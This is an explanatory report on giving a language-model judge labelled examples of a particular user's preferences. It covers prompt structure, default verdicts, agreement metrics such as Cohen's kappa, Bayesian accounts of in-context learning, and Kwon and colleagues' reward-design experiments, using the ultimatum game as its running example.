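# Showing a language-model judge examples of what a user wants

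## What a judge's prompt contains and where the examples go

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces words likely to follow it. Researchers and companies use these models for evaluation as well as writing. They describe a task, paste in the item to evaluate, ask a question about it and treat the model's reply as a verdict. A model used this way is called a judge (usually "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature), and the text that goes into it is the prompt. Judges grade chatbot answers, filter training data and check the work of other programs, largely because human graders cost much more.

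Most judges apply the same standard for everybody, checking whether the answer is accurate, helpful and clear. A judge can also stand in for one particular person, whose standard may be different. An easy way for that person to convey their standard is to put a few past outcomes in the prompt, along with their own verdict on each. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples affect the judge only while they are in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change.

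### One outcome or two

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by how many candidates they receive at once. With one candidate, the judge returns either a yes or no or a numerical score. The score can be on any scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a template that asks for a score from 1 to 10, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100. Turning a score into a yes or no requires choosing a cut-off.

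When given two candidates, the judge picks the better one, though some prompts also allow a tie. If the prompt includes the user's earlier choices, each appears as a pair with a label. In *EpiPersona* (2026), for example, every past conversation comes with two replies and the word "First" or "Second" to show which one the user chose.

### The four pieces of a prompt

The definitions all use one example, which comes from the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the example, a user has an automated agent play the responder and wants it to reject any split that gives the user less than 60% of the sum. The user wants this even though accepting any positive amount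 pays more than rejecting it.

The prompt below has four parts: the task, what the user wants, the outcome to judge, and the question. This layout comes from *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

> Two players divide 100 dollars. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts, each player gets the suggested share. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. An agent plays the responder on behalf of a user.
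>
> Past outcomes, with the user's verdict:
> The agent accepted 70 dollars. Did the user want this? Yes.
> The agent accepted 55 dollars. Did the user want this? No.
> The agent accepted 20 dollars. Did the user want this? No.
>
> New outcome: the agent accepted 50 dollars.
>
> Did the user want this? Answer Yes or No.

An ordinary judge's prompt contains no information about a particular user. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges for computer code, writes the verdict J as LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r is the response or responses to judge, q is the question, and ⊕ means joining the texts. A judge for a particular user adds a term, u, for the information about that user: LLM(p ⊕ u ⊕ r ⊕ q). The rest of this report is about what to put in u.

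The judge replies in text, which a program has to convert into something it can count. For the prompt above, the program searches the reply for "yes" or "no" and records 1 or 0. Replies with neither word need a separate rule, such as leaving them out. Many recent prompts specify a stricter format. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models return every verdict as a JSON object, a labelled record that software can read directly. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a JSON object with two entries, a rationale and the number 1 or 2 for the better response.

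The resulting number can go into a table of results or serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to take the well-rewarded ones more often. When a judge supplies the reward, each round starts with the agent playing a game, after which a script describes the outcome in a sentence and inserts it as the third piece of the prompt. The judge answers, the parser turns the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent updates. The user writes the second piece once, before training starts, and may never look at the individual verdicts. If the judge wrongly approves of accepting 50 dollars, the agent will learn to do so.

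### The same wish in other forms

The prompt above conveys the wish through three labelled examples. Three other texts could take their place:

| Form | Text for the second piece |
|---|---|
| One example with an explanation | The agent accepted 55 dollars. Did the user want this? No, because 55 out of 100 is less than the 60% the user insists on. |
| Description | The user wants the agent to reject any split that gives the user less than 60% of the sum, even though rejecting pays nothing. |
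| Rubric | Work out the user's share of the sum. If it is 60% or more, give 1 point for accepting and 0 for rejecting. If it is less than 60%, give 1 point for rejecting and 0 for accepting. Give no credit for the amount of money earned or for an even split. |

(With the rubric, the final question would ask for points instead of a yes or no.)

The description and the three labelled examples give the judge different information. The examples fit any cut-off above 55 dollars and up to 70. Every example splits 100 dollars, so they also fit a user who wants at least 60 dollars whatever the total. The description settles in one sentence what the cut-off is and whether it depends on the total, provided that the user knows the rule and can put it into words. Many people would recognise a bad split when they saw it without having a percentage in mind.

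An explanation can fall anywhere between the two. The one in the table states the whole rule, so a judge that does well with it may be relying only on the explanation and learning nothing from the example. "The share was too small" would not have revealed the cut-off.

In practice, prompts often mix these forms, which makes results harder to interpret. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compare prompts at three levels of detail. Their short version adds fuller instructions and three or four examples to the bare task. Their long version adds scoring rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. When a longer prompt changes the verdicts in a design like this, it is unclear whether the examples caused the change.

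### Default verdicts and atypical preferences

Without its second piece, the prompt contains nothing about the user, but the judge still answers. This answer is the default verdict.

By default, a judge would probably approve of accepting 50 dollars out of 100, whether it goes by money or by common ideas of fairness. A judge that goes by money would approve of every accepted offer, because some money is better than none. One that goes by fairness would approve of an even split but object to very low offers.

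Human players come closer to the second pattern. In the meta-analyses compiled by Schank and Miller (2026) in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, the lowest share that responders will accept averages 27.1%. Proposers offer 41.5% on average and most often exactly half, and rejections become very rare once the offer reaches half. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) adds that people tend to consider an offer of more than half inappropriate because it is unfair to the proposer. A demand for 60% is therefore odd by human standards.

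The evidence on whether language models reject low offers is mixed. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models play the responder and name the smallest offer they would take. GPT-4o answered one dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also settled for less than human players do, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models turned down low offers unless the prompt told them to maximise their payoff, though results varied between models and prompts. In all these studies the models played the game themselves, and they might judge an outcome for somebody else differently. Running the prompt without its second piece therefore seems a better way to find the default than guessing from these results.

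Whichever pattern the judge follows, by default it approves of accepting 50 or 55 dollars, and the user does not. An atypical preference is one that often contradicts the judge's default verdict, regardless of how many people share it.

A diagnostic example is one where the user's label differs from the judge's default verdict. "Accepted 55 dollars: No" is diagnostic for both kinds of judge. "Accepted 20 dollars: No" is diagnostic for the judge that goes by money, but the one that goes by fairness would probably have rejected 20 dollars without the example. "Accepted 70 dollars: Yes" is diagnostic for neither, but without it every label would be No, and the examples would fit a user who wants nothing accepted. Label balance is the proportion of each label among the examples, here one Yes to two No. Both the balance and the order of the examples can sway verdicts on their own.

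### Counting examples

Researchers call the examples in a prompt "shots". A zero-shot prompt has none, and a few-shot prompt has a handful. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used one, two, four or eight of a given person's labelled comparisons. A many-shot prompt has dozens, hundreds or more, up to the model's limit on prompt length. There is no agreed number at which few-shot becomes many-shot.

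A zero-shot prompt has no examples, but it may still describe the user. A zero-shot verdict is therefore the default verdict only if the prompt contains no other information about the user. The baseline in He and colleagues' study, which they call the Base Judge, meets that condition because it has no examples and no description of the person.

### Measuring agreement with the user

For a yes/no judge, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of outcomes on which the verdict matches the user's label. For pairs, it is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the outcome the user picked. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right. He and colleagues also let people answer "neutral", so guessing gets about 33% in their study, and their percentages look low compared with those from two-way choices.

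The acceptance rate is the share of outcomes to which a yes/no judge answers yes. It requires no labels from the user and quickly exposes a judge that approves nearly everything. It differs from the leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report, which is the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful approvals.

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one label dominates, because two raters who both answer no most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side answers yes and no. Then

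κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Negative values are possible.

In each of 100 invented outcomes, the agent accepted an offer for a share of 100 dollars. The user got 60 dollars or more in 20 of them, 50 to 59 in another 20, and less than 50 in the other 60, and approves of only the first 20. If the examples in the prompt don't affect the judge and it approves of every outcome of 50 dollars or more, it approves of 40. It matches the user on 20 approvals and 60 rejections, so P_o is 0.80. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of cases and no in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so P_e is 0.56. Kappa is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. The next table compares this judge with three others on the same outcomes.

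| Judge answers yes to | Acceptance rate | Agreement | Kappa | Correct on the 20 offers of 50 to 59 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offers of 50 dollars or more | 40% | 80% | 0.55 | 0 |
| nothing | 0% | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| everything | 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| offers of 60 dollars or more | 20% | 100% | 1 | 20 |

The first judge has learned nothing from the user, yet its raw agreement of 0.80 and kappa of 0.55 would look respectable in a results table. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical case with 0.80 and 0.59. These scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the judges.

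Kappa corrects for the chance agreement that lopsided labels produce, but not for agreement that arises because the user and the default verdict coincide. Another weakness is that a few disagreements on a rare label can outweigh high raw agreement, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas just below zero for this reason. Only the 20 offers between 50 and 59 dollars, where the user and the default differ, show that the examples had no effect on the first judge. Those 20 are not enough by themselves, since the judge that answers no to everything gets all of them right. The acceptance rate or the score on the remaining 80 offers is needed to catch that judge.

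For any user who disagrees with the default verdict on a share d of the test outcomes, a judge unaffected by the examples scores 1 − d. If d is 5%, that judge scores 95%, and even a perfect judge can score only five points higher. Good results for a typical user are therefore weak evidence that examples work. For an atypical user, d is large, so the judge scores badly unless the examples change its verdicts.

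The size of d depends on which outcomes are tested as well as on the user. If every test outcome were an even split, the 60% user and the default would disagree every time. With only one-dollar offers, the conflict would not show up at all if the judge goes by fairness.

He and colleagues isolate a similar set of cases among real people, the items on which one annotator's label differs from the majority label. These make up 20.2% of the items in one of their two tasks and 23.3% in the other. Any method that always predicts the majority label therefore scores zero on them. However, the human majority only approximates the judge's own default, so a model may give the dissenting label even without any examples in the prompt.

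## Theory of how examples move a judge off its default

For an atypical user, a few labelled examples must override the judge's default verdict. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the number of examples that should take. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that language models approximate this calculation without being trained to do it.

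Their argument starts with the idea that each document a model learns from has a hidden theme, or concept. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model must infer the concept from the words so far. It makes the same inference when a prompt lists two famous people with their nationalities and stops after "Marie Curie was", so it continues with "Polish". In a judge's prompt, the concept to infer is the user's rule.

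### Adding up the evidence

Let A be the atypical rule and D the default rule, and let example i consist of an outcome x_i and a label y_i. If these are the only two rules, and each label depends only on the rule and its own outcome, then

log [P(A | examples) / P(D | examples)] = log [P(A) / P(D)] + Σ log [P(y_i | x_i, A) / P(y_i | x_i, D)]

The left side is the judge's log-odds for the atypical rule given the examples. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds. Each example adds its log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable its label is under A than under D.

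In the ultimatum game, the user wants at least 60% of the sum, while a judge that defaults to fairness approves of 50% or more. Suppose the judge starts with a 5% probability that the user follows the 60% rule and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong. The label in "Accepted 55 dollars: No" has a probability of 0.9 under the user's rule and 0.1 under the default, so it multiplies the odds of the user's rule by 9. The odds start at about 0.053 (5 to 95). One diagnostic example like this raises them to 0.47, a probability of 32%. A second raises the probability to 81%, and a third to 97.5%. In natural logarithms, the log odds start at −2.94 and rise by 2.20 with each example.

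The verdict on a new offer of 55 dollars changes only after the second example, which makes the 60% rule the more probable one. Someone who tried only one example and saw no change might think it had no effect.

"Accepted 20 dollars: No" has a probability of 0.9 under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. A mislabeled example such as "Accepted 55 dollars: Yes" divides the odds by 9, which cancels one good example.

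The answer depends heavily on the two assumed numbers:

| Diagnostic examples | Prior 5%, 10% of labels wrong | Prior 1%, 10% wrong | Prior 5%, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 8% | 11% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% | 22% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 88% | 40% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 61% |

The error rate here is the one the judge assumes, so even a user who never makes a mistake has to give more examples if the judge treats their labels as unreliable.

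These counts include only diagnostic examples, and a random sample contains others too. If the two rules disagree on 30% of outcomes, it takes ten random examples on average to get three diagnostic ones, but a sample of ten has a 38% chance of containing fewer than three. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, the 50% and 60% rules disagree on only a tenth of them. It then takes about thirty random examples to get three diagnostic ones, and a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none. A user can avoid most of this waste by labelling a batch, running the judge on it without examples, and using the cases it gets wrong as the examples in the prompt.

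### Locating a cut-off

With only two rules to choose from, the judge never has to ask whether the cut-off is 60% or 57%. A real user's cut-off could be anywhere. If the labels contain no mistakes, the examples narrow it down to the gap between the highest offer the user turned down and the lowest one they approved. For n offers drawn evenly at random and a cut-off c, written as a fraction of the sum, the average width of that gap is

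(2 − c^(n+1) − (1 − c)^(n+1)) / (n + 1)

For ten offers and a cut-off of 0.6, this comes to 0.18, which is wide enough to leave doubt about many offers near the cut-off.

Choosing the offers works much better than drawing them at random. The first offer is the midpoint, 50 dollars, which the user rejects. The cut-off must be above 50, so the next offer is 75, which the user approves. The next midpoints are 62.50 (approved) and 56.25 (rejected). After four labels the cut-off lies between 56.25 and 62.50 dollars, a gap of about 6 dollars. Random offers would need about 31 labels to narrow it that far.

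Halving has two weaknesses. If the user gets 10% of labels wrong, the chance that all four are right is only 66%, and one early wrong label permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Halving also assumes that the rule is a cut-off on the share and not, say, a minimum in dollars.

Some systems choose the questions and do the updating in a separate program. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), the program keeps many guesses about how much the user cares about each feature of an option. After each choice between two options, it gives more weight to the guesses that made that choice likely. The language model supplies the features and writes the questions, along with an example of each option. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) also uses the model in the updating, through its scores for how likely a user is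 to give a certain answer. Most judges run without such a program, so any updating has to happen inside the model.

### Rules outside the training data

If a rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the concept behind the prompt is among those that generated the training text. They also assume that the text comes from hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which unseen states produce the words. Under these conditions, they prove that prediction accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough evidence to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples. The theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't specify how accurate predictions will be after three or ten examples.

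They also tested the idea on small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the prompts came from five new concepts, examples no longer helped.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves a limit that applies directly to users. In its setting, every response has measurable features, each user gives every feature a weight, and users tend to choose the response with the higher weighted total. The judge is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with a single layer and simplified attention. It averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses, then multiplies the average by a matrix fixed during training.

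Suppose the replies differ in only one feature, such as whether they contain a joke, and the users in training who like jokes choose the reply with the joke 73% of the time. The matrix is then right for those users. For a new user who chooses the joke 98% of the time, the judge predicts 89%. More examples don't help, because the average barely grows as a preference becomes very strong, and no fixed matrix can correct for that at every strength. With one feature, the judge still picks the right reply, but with several, the error can change which reply it picks.

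Sun and colleagues claim that the problem extends to expressive transformers with unlimited data, but their proof covers only the one-layer network. With enough varied comparisons, ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from the same binary choices, so the labels contain the information and a bigger model might extract it. As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose recording how long the user takes to decide, because strong preferences produce quick choices.

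### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Researchers disagree about whether examples only help the model recognise a task it already knows, which it then does as it always would, or teach it which label goes with which input. To match an atypical user, the judge has to learn at least some of these labels from the examples. If it only recognised the task as "rating splits of money" and applied its usual standard, it would give its default verdict.

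In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence for recognition. They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores generally fell further when they replaced the example inputs with unrelated text, by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

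The random-label result is weaker evidence than it looks that models ignore labels. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones support the normal rule and half support its reverse. The evidence roughly cancels, so a perfect Bayesian would stay with its prior, just like a model that ignored the labels. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, which separates the two explanations. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples. A model trained to use examples kept 92% of the gain they had given it. Under the 10% error rate from earlier, 16 wrong labels would multiply the odds of the reversed rule by more than a thousand trillion, so these models gave the labels very little weight.

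In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) repeated the reversal with more models. They used 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the example labels but not the test answers, so a model that perfectly followed fully flipped labels would score 0%. With every label flipped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so its difficulty was with labels that contradicted what it had already learned. This result was discouraging at the time because most current judges have also been trained to follow instructions.

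Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions from the prompt and replaced the labels with abstract ones (numbers, letters or symbols), reassigned for each test item. With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters scored above chance with eight examples, but accuracy stayed about the same with larger models or more examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well on abstract labels as on ordinary ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

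Abstract labels are a limited test of learning, because a model that labels positive reviews "1" still relies on a distinction between positive and negative that it already had. Pan and colleagues concede that this might be an advanced form of recognition. The case of the 60% user also mixes recognition with learning. The model's training data surely included people who insist on a minimum share, but the model has to get this user's number from the examples.

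Later work suggests that both processes exist. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate heads for each process. Disabling the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while disabling the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more strongly learn less well from examples.

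### Flipped labels in newer models

The claim that only very large models can follow flipped labels has not held up well. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a passage, including some with just over a billion parameters. Its standard was lower than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, though, because any gain from the examples counted as learning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found much less flexibility in small models. On two sets of film reviews, their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, close to chance.

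*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest parallel to a yes/no judge. The researchers asked the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was something it would say. The examples in the prompt answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, which the model rarely does by default. As examples accumulated, the probability of answering in character rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. A task with rearranged labels for financial news gave similar results. So an instruction-trained model with 8 billion parameters can move a long way from its default, given enough examples. But the researchers picked characters that they expected the model to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples, so it might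 need more for an arbitrary user.

This flexibility may have a drawback for large models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues that they pick up on more features of the examples, so noise distracts them more. If that is right, a careless label harms a large judge more than a small one.

### Where the Bayesian account fails

The evidence in the formula is a sum, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it. Examples are exchangeable when their order carries no information, as with a user's verdicts on unrelated outcomes. An exact Bayesian who treated them as exchangeable would reach the same verdict in any order. Experiments on real judges confirm that language models' verdicts depend on the order. Xie and colleagues saw this even in their artificial setting, where accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points across the 24 possible orders of the same four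 examples.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. They had models continue a series of coin flips. The flips a model makes up contain no new information about the coin, so on average its prediction for a late flip should equal its prediction for the next one. After 50 real flips, most models met this requirement over the next 25 invented ones, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common over 100 invented flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple series of patients with symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

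That conclusion holds for data whose order is irrelevant. In ordinary text, later sentences depend on earlier ones, so a model might assume that order matters and still apply Bayes' theorem correctly. The theory could then still hold, but the verdicts a user gets would still depend on the order of the examples.

Tests of single updates have had mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) also used coin flips and found that models updated roughly as they should but started from poor priors. Examples influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared expected and observed updates in five model families and found a closer match in larger and more capable models. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate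 Bayes' rule when they update in context.

Another departure affects how many examples to collect. Bigelow and colleagues could fit their curves only by letting evidence build up more slowly than the number of examples N:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples add less evidence. With α = 0, every example counts in full, as in the calculation for the 60% user. The atypical rule becomes more probable after N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. The study also tested direct changes to the model's internal activations. With an extra term for these changes, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than single verdicts.

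If α were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of N, and reaching 97.5% would take nine diagnostic examples, so the earlier estimate of three is closer to a minimum. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits the same curve to a task about learning the structure of a network, attributes the diminishing returns to overlapping information in the examples. It also proposes that complicated rules have a lower prior. On that view, a user who wants 60% except from friends would need more examples than one who always wants 60%, even before counting those needed to identify the exception.

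A judge can also infer the right rule and fail to use it. *BayesBench* (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters evidence over several turns, and in some tasks filtered that evidence through a user's persona. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. Asking a judge to state the user's rule is therefore a poor substitute for checking its verdicts on new outcomes.

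## Experiments in which the user's objective was known

A judge can infer the wrong rule from a user's examples and still give plausible verdicts. The simplest way to catch this is to use an invented user whose rule is known. An experimenter picks a rule, labels a few examples according to it, and shows the judge the examples but not the rule. The experimenter then counts how many of the judge's verdicts on new outcomes follow the rule.

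Kwon and colleagues did this with the ultimatum game and a negotiation task, then trained agents on the verdicts. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, credits them with being the first to use a language model to design such an agent's rewards. Their judge was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that newer models replaced years ago. They report both labelling accuracy, which is the share of verdicts during training that match the hidden rule, and agent accuracy, which is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies that rule. For comparison, they trained a small neural network from scratch on the same labelled examples and used its verdicts as rewards.

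### Offers of money

In the ultimatum game, the agent played the responder for five invented users. Two reject any offer below a fixed share of the sum, 30% for one and 60% for the other. Two others reject an unfair split only if it gives them less than a fixed amount, 10 dollars for one and 100 dollars for the other. The last user rejects any offer that isn't exactly half.

The prompt contained either ten examples without explanations or one example with a short explanation, and the test consisted of 50 randomly generated splits. With ten examples, the judge and the small network did about equally well, though Kwon and colleagues gave the network an advantage by keeping whichever version scored best on the test splits. With one explained example, the judge's accuracy stayed high and the network's dropped, but the network took only numbers as input and did not receive the explanation. Overall,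 the judge's accuracy averaged 0.91 and the network's 0.67. The agents were about as accurate as the verdicts used to train them.

Kwon and colleagues did not measure the judge's default verdicts for this game, so the 0.91 is hard to interpret. The next table shows how a judge that ignored the examples would score if the offers were spread evenly between nothing and the whole sum.

| User accepts | Judge that approves of accepting anything | Judge that approves of accepting half or more |
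|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 70% | 80% |
| 60% or more | 40% | 90% |
| exactly half | almost 0% | about 50% |

If text-davinci-002 judged splits by money when it had no examples, a score near 0.9 for the 60% user would mean that the examples had changed a great many verdicts. If it judged by fairness, the examples might have changed none, because only about five of the 50 test splits would fall between 50% and 60%.

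The judge and the small network both perfectly matched the user who insists on exactly half, the user who departs furthest from both defaults. Kwon and colleagues call both results trivial. Random splits are rarely exactly even, so this user would have wanted almost every offer rejected, and a judge that always favoured rejection would have scored close to 100%. A better test would include many even splits.

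### Negotiating styles

The second task, DealOrNoDeal, is longer. Two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. Each item has a different value to each player, and neither knows the other's values. They take turns making proposals, for up to 100 moves, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice is the agent in training, and Bob is a fixed program.

Kwon and colleagues wanted Alice to negotiate in one of four styles. For each style, the judge saw three past negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short explanation, but not the rule that defined the style. The table shows how the trained agents behaved.

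| Style | Hidden rule | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were distinct | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

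Labelling accuracy averaged 0.90 for the judge and 0.50 for the small network. The network needed hundreds of additional labelled negotiations to match the judge's accuracy. Agents trained with the judge satisfied the hidden rule 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those trained with the network and 84% for those trained on the rule itself.

The versatile style is the exception, and it shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. The network answered no to 96% of negotiations. Alice was not versatile in about 70% of them, so the network's labelling accuracy was similar to the judge's. But the agent trained with the network did much worse than the judge's, because it almost never received a reward and so had little to learn from.

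These results are weaker evidence about atypical users than they seem. The question at the end of the prompt named the style, so the judge didn't have to infer from the examples that it was looking for stubbornness. The small network had no prior information about what "stubborn" means, which explains at least part of the gap between them. The task also didn't require the judge to abandon its own standard, since it could correctly decide whether Alice was a push-over even if it rated push-overs as bad negotiators. Judging for a user who wants their agent to give in is harder if the prompt asks only whether the outcome was good.

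Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten people whose rules the researchers did not know. Each person chose a style from the list or made one up. Four chose styles such as polite or considerate, four chose styles such as stubborn or ambitious, and two chose versatile. The participants then looked through ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and picked three: one that showed the chosen style, one that did not, and a third of either kind. They labelled and explained each one, and these examples went into the judge's prompt.

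For each person, the researchers trained one agent with that prompt and another with the yes and no labels flipped. Both agents then played ten test negotiations, and the person rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched their style. The agents trained with the correct labels averaged 3.72 and those trained with flipped labels averaged 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

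The users' labels and explanations changed what the agents learned. How much they helped is less clear, because nobody rated an agent whose judge was given only the name of the style. An agent trained on the word "polite" alone might also have scored 3.72.

The flipped prompt, which labels polite negotiations as not polite, is the closest thing in the study to an atypical preference. The low ratings suggest that the judge followed those labels, which would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that text-davinci-002 could follow flipped labels. But a confused judge could also have produced an agent that users rated badly. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to check whether the second agent was rude or just erratic.

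### How much the explanations contribute

When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from the single example in the ultimatum game, labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 points on average and agent accuracy by 28.8. One unexplained example fits many rules, and even an explanation that mentions only the share of the sum eliminates some of them. The judge had therefore done well with an example plus a partial description.

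Kwon and colleagues included the phrase "Let's think step by step" in their explanations to encourage the judge to reason before it answered. Removing the explanation may also have removed some of that reasoning, so the 31.67 points might not all come from lost information about the user.

They tested the explanations again on the stubborn style, this time as one of several changes to the prompt:

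| Prompt | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| "Headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" in place of "stubborn" | 0.91 |
| Other example negotiations | 0.93 |
| Other explanations, or none | 0.79 |
| Small network, for comparison | 0.58 |

The other negotiations included one set with mixed labels, one with only positive labels and one with only negative labels, so in this test label balance seems to have mattered little. Explanations made the most difference. However, the 0.79 averages two sets of alternative explanations with a prompt that had none, so it doesn't show how far accuracy falls when a user gives no reasons. And since every version kept the word "stubborn" or a synonym for it, the judge could have got many verdicts right without any help from the examples. A made-up word would have separated the two. (Removing the description of the game from the ultimatum prompt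 had no consistent effect. Accuracy rose by 8% with one explained example and fell by 4.4% with ten unexplained ones.)

Later experiments on other tasks had mixed results for explanations. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) showed models wrong and right answers to maths problems side by side, and found that adding a written explanation of each mistake made a negligible difference. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had models label what a text reveals about its speaker. When the researchers removed the detailed rules and corner cases from the prompt, leaving general definitions and one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash did noticeably worse on five of nine labels. But three models did slightly better on the label "serious", perhaps because the detailed rules had been too restrictive. On that label, the reason Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave was about the example in the prompt, rather than the text it was meant to label, in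 76% of cases.

These findings are compatible if explanations help mainly when they add information the model lacks. The standard for a correct maths answer is the same for everybody, so a model can infer why an answer was wrong, but it cannot infer from general knowledge that a particular user wants 60%. If this is right, explanations should help atypical users most, provided those users know their own reasons.

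### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the judge could manage without examples when the objective has a well-known name. They used four standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In each, both players choose between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes. The judge had to pick the outcomes that satisfied one of four concepts:

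- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs;
- equality, the same payoff for both players;
- Rawlsian fairness, the best result for whichever player gets less;
- Pareto-optimality, where neither player can get more unless the other gets less.

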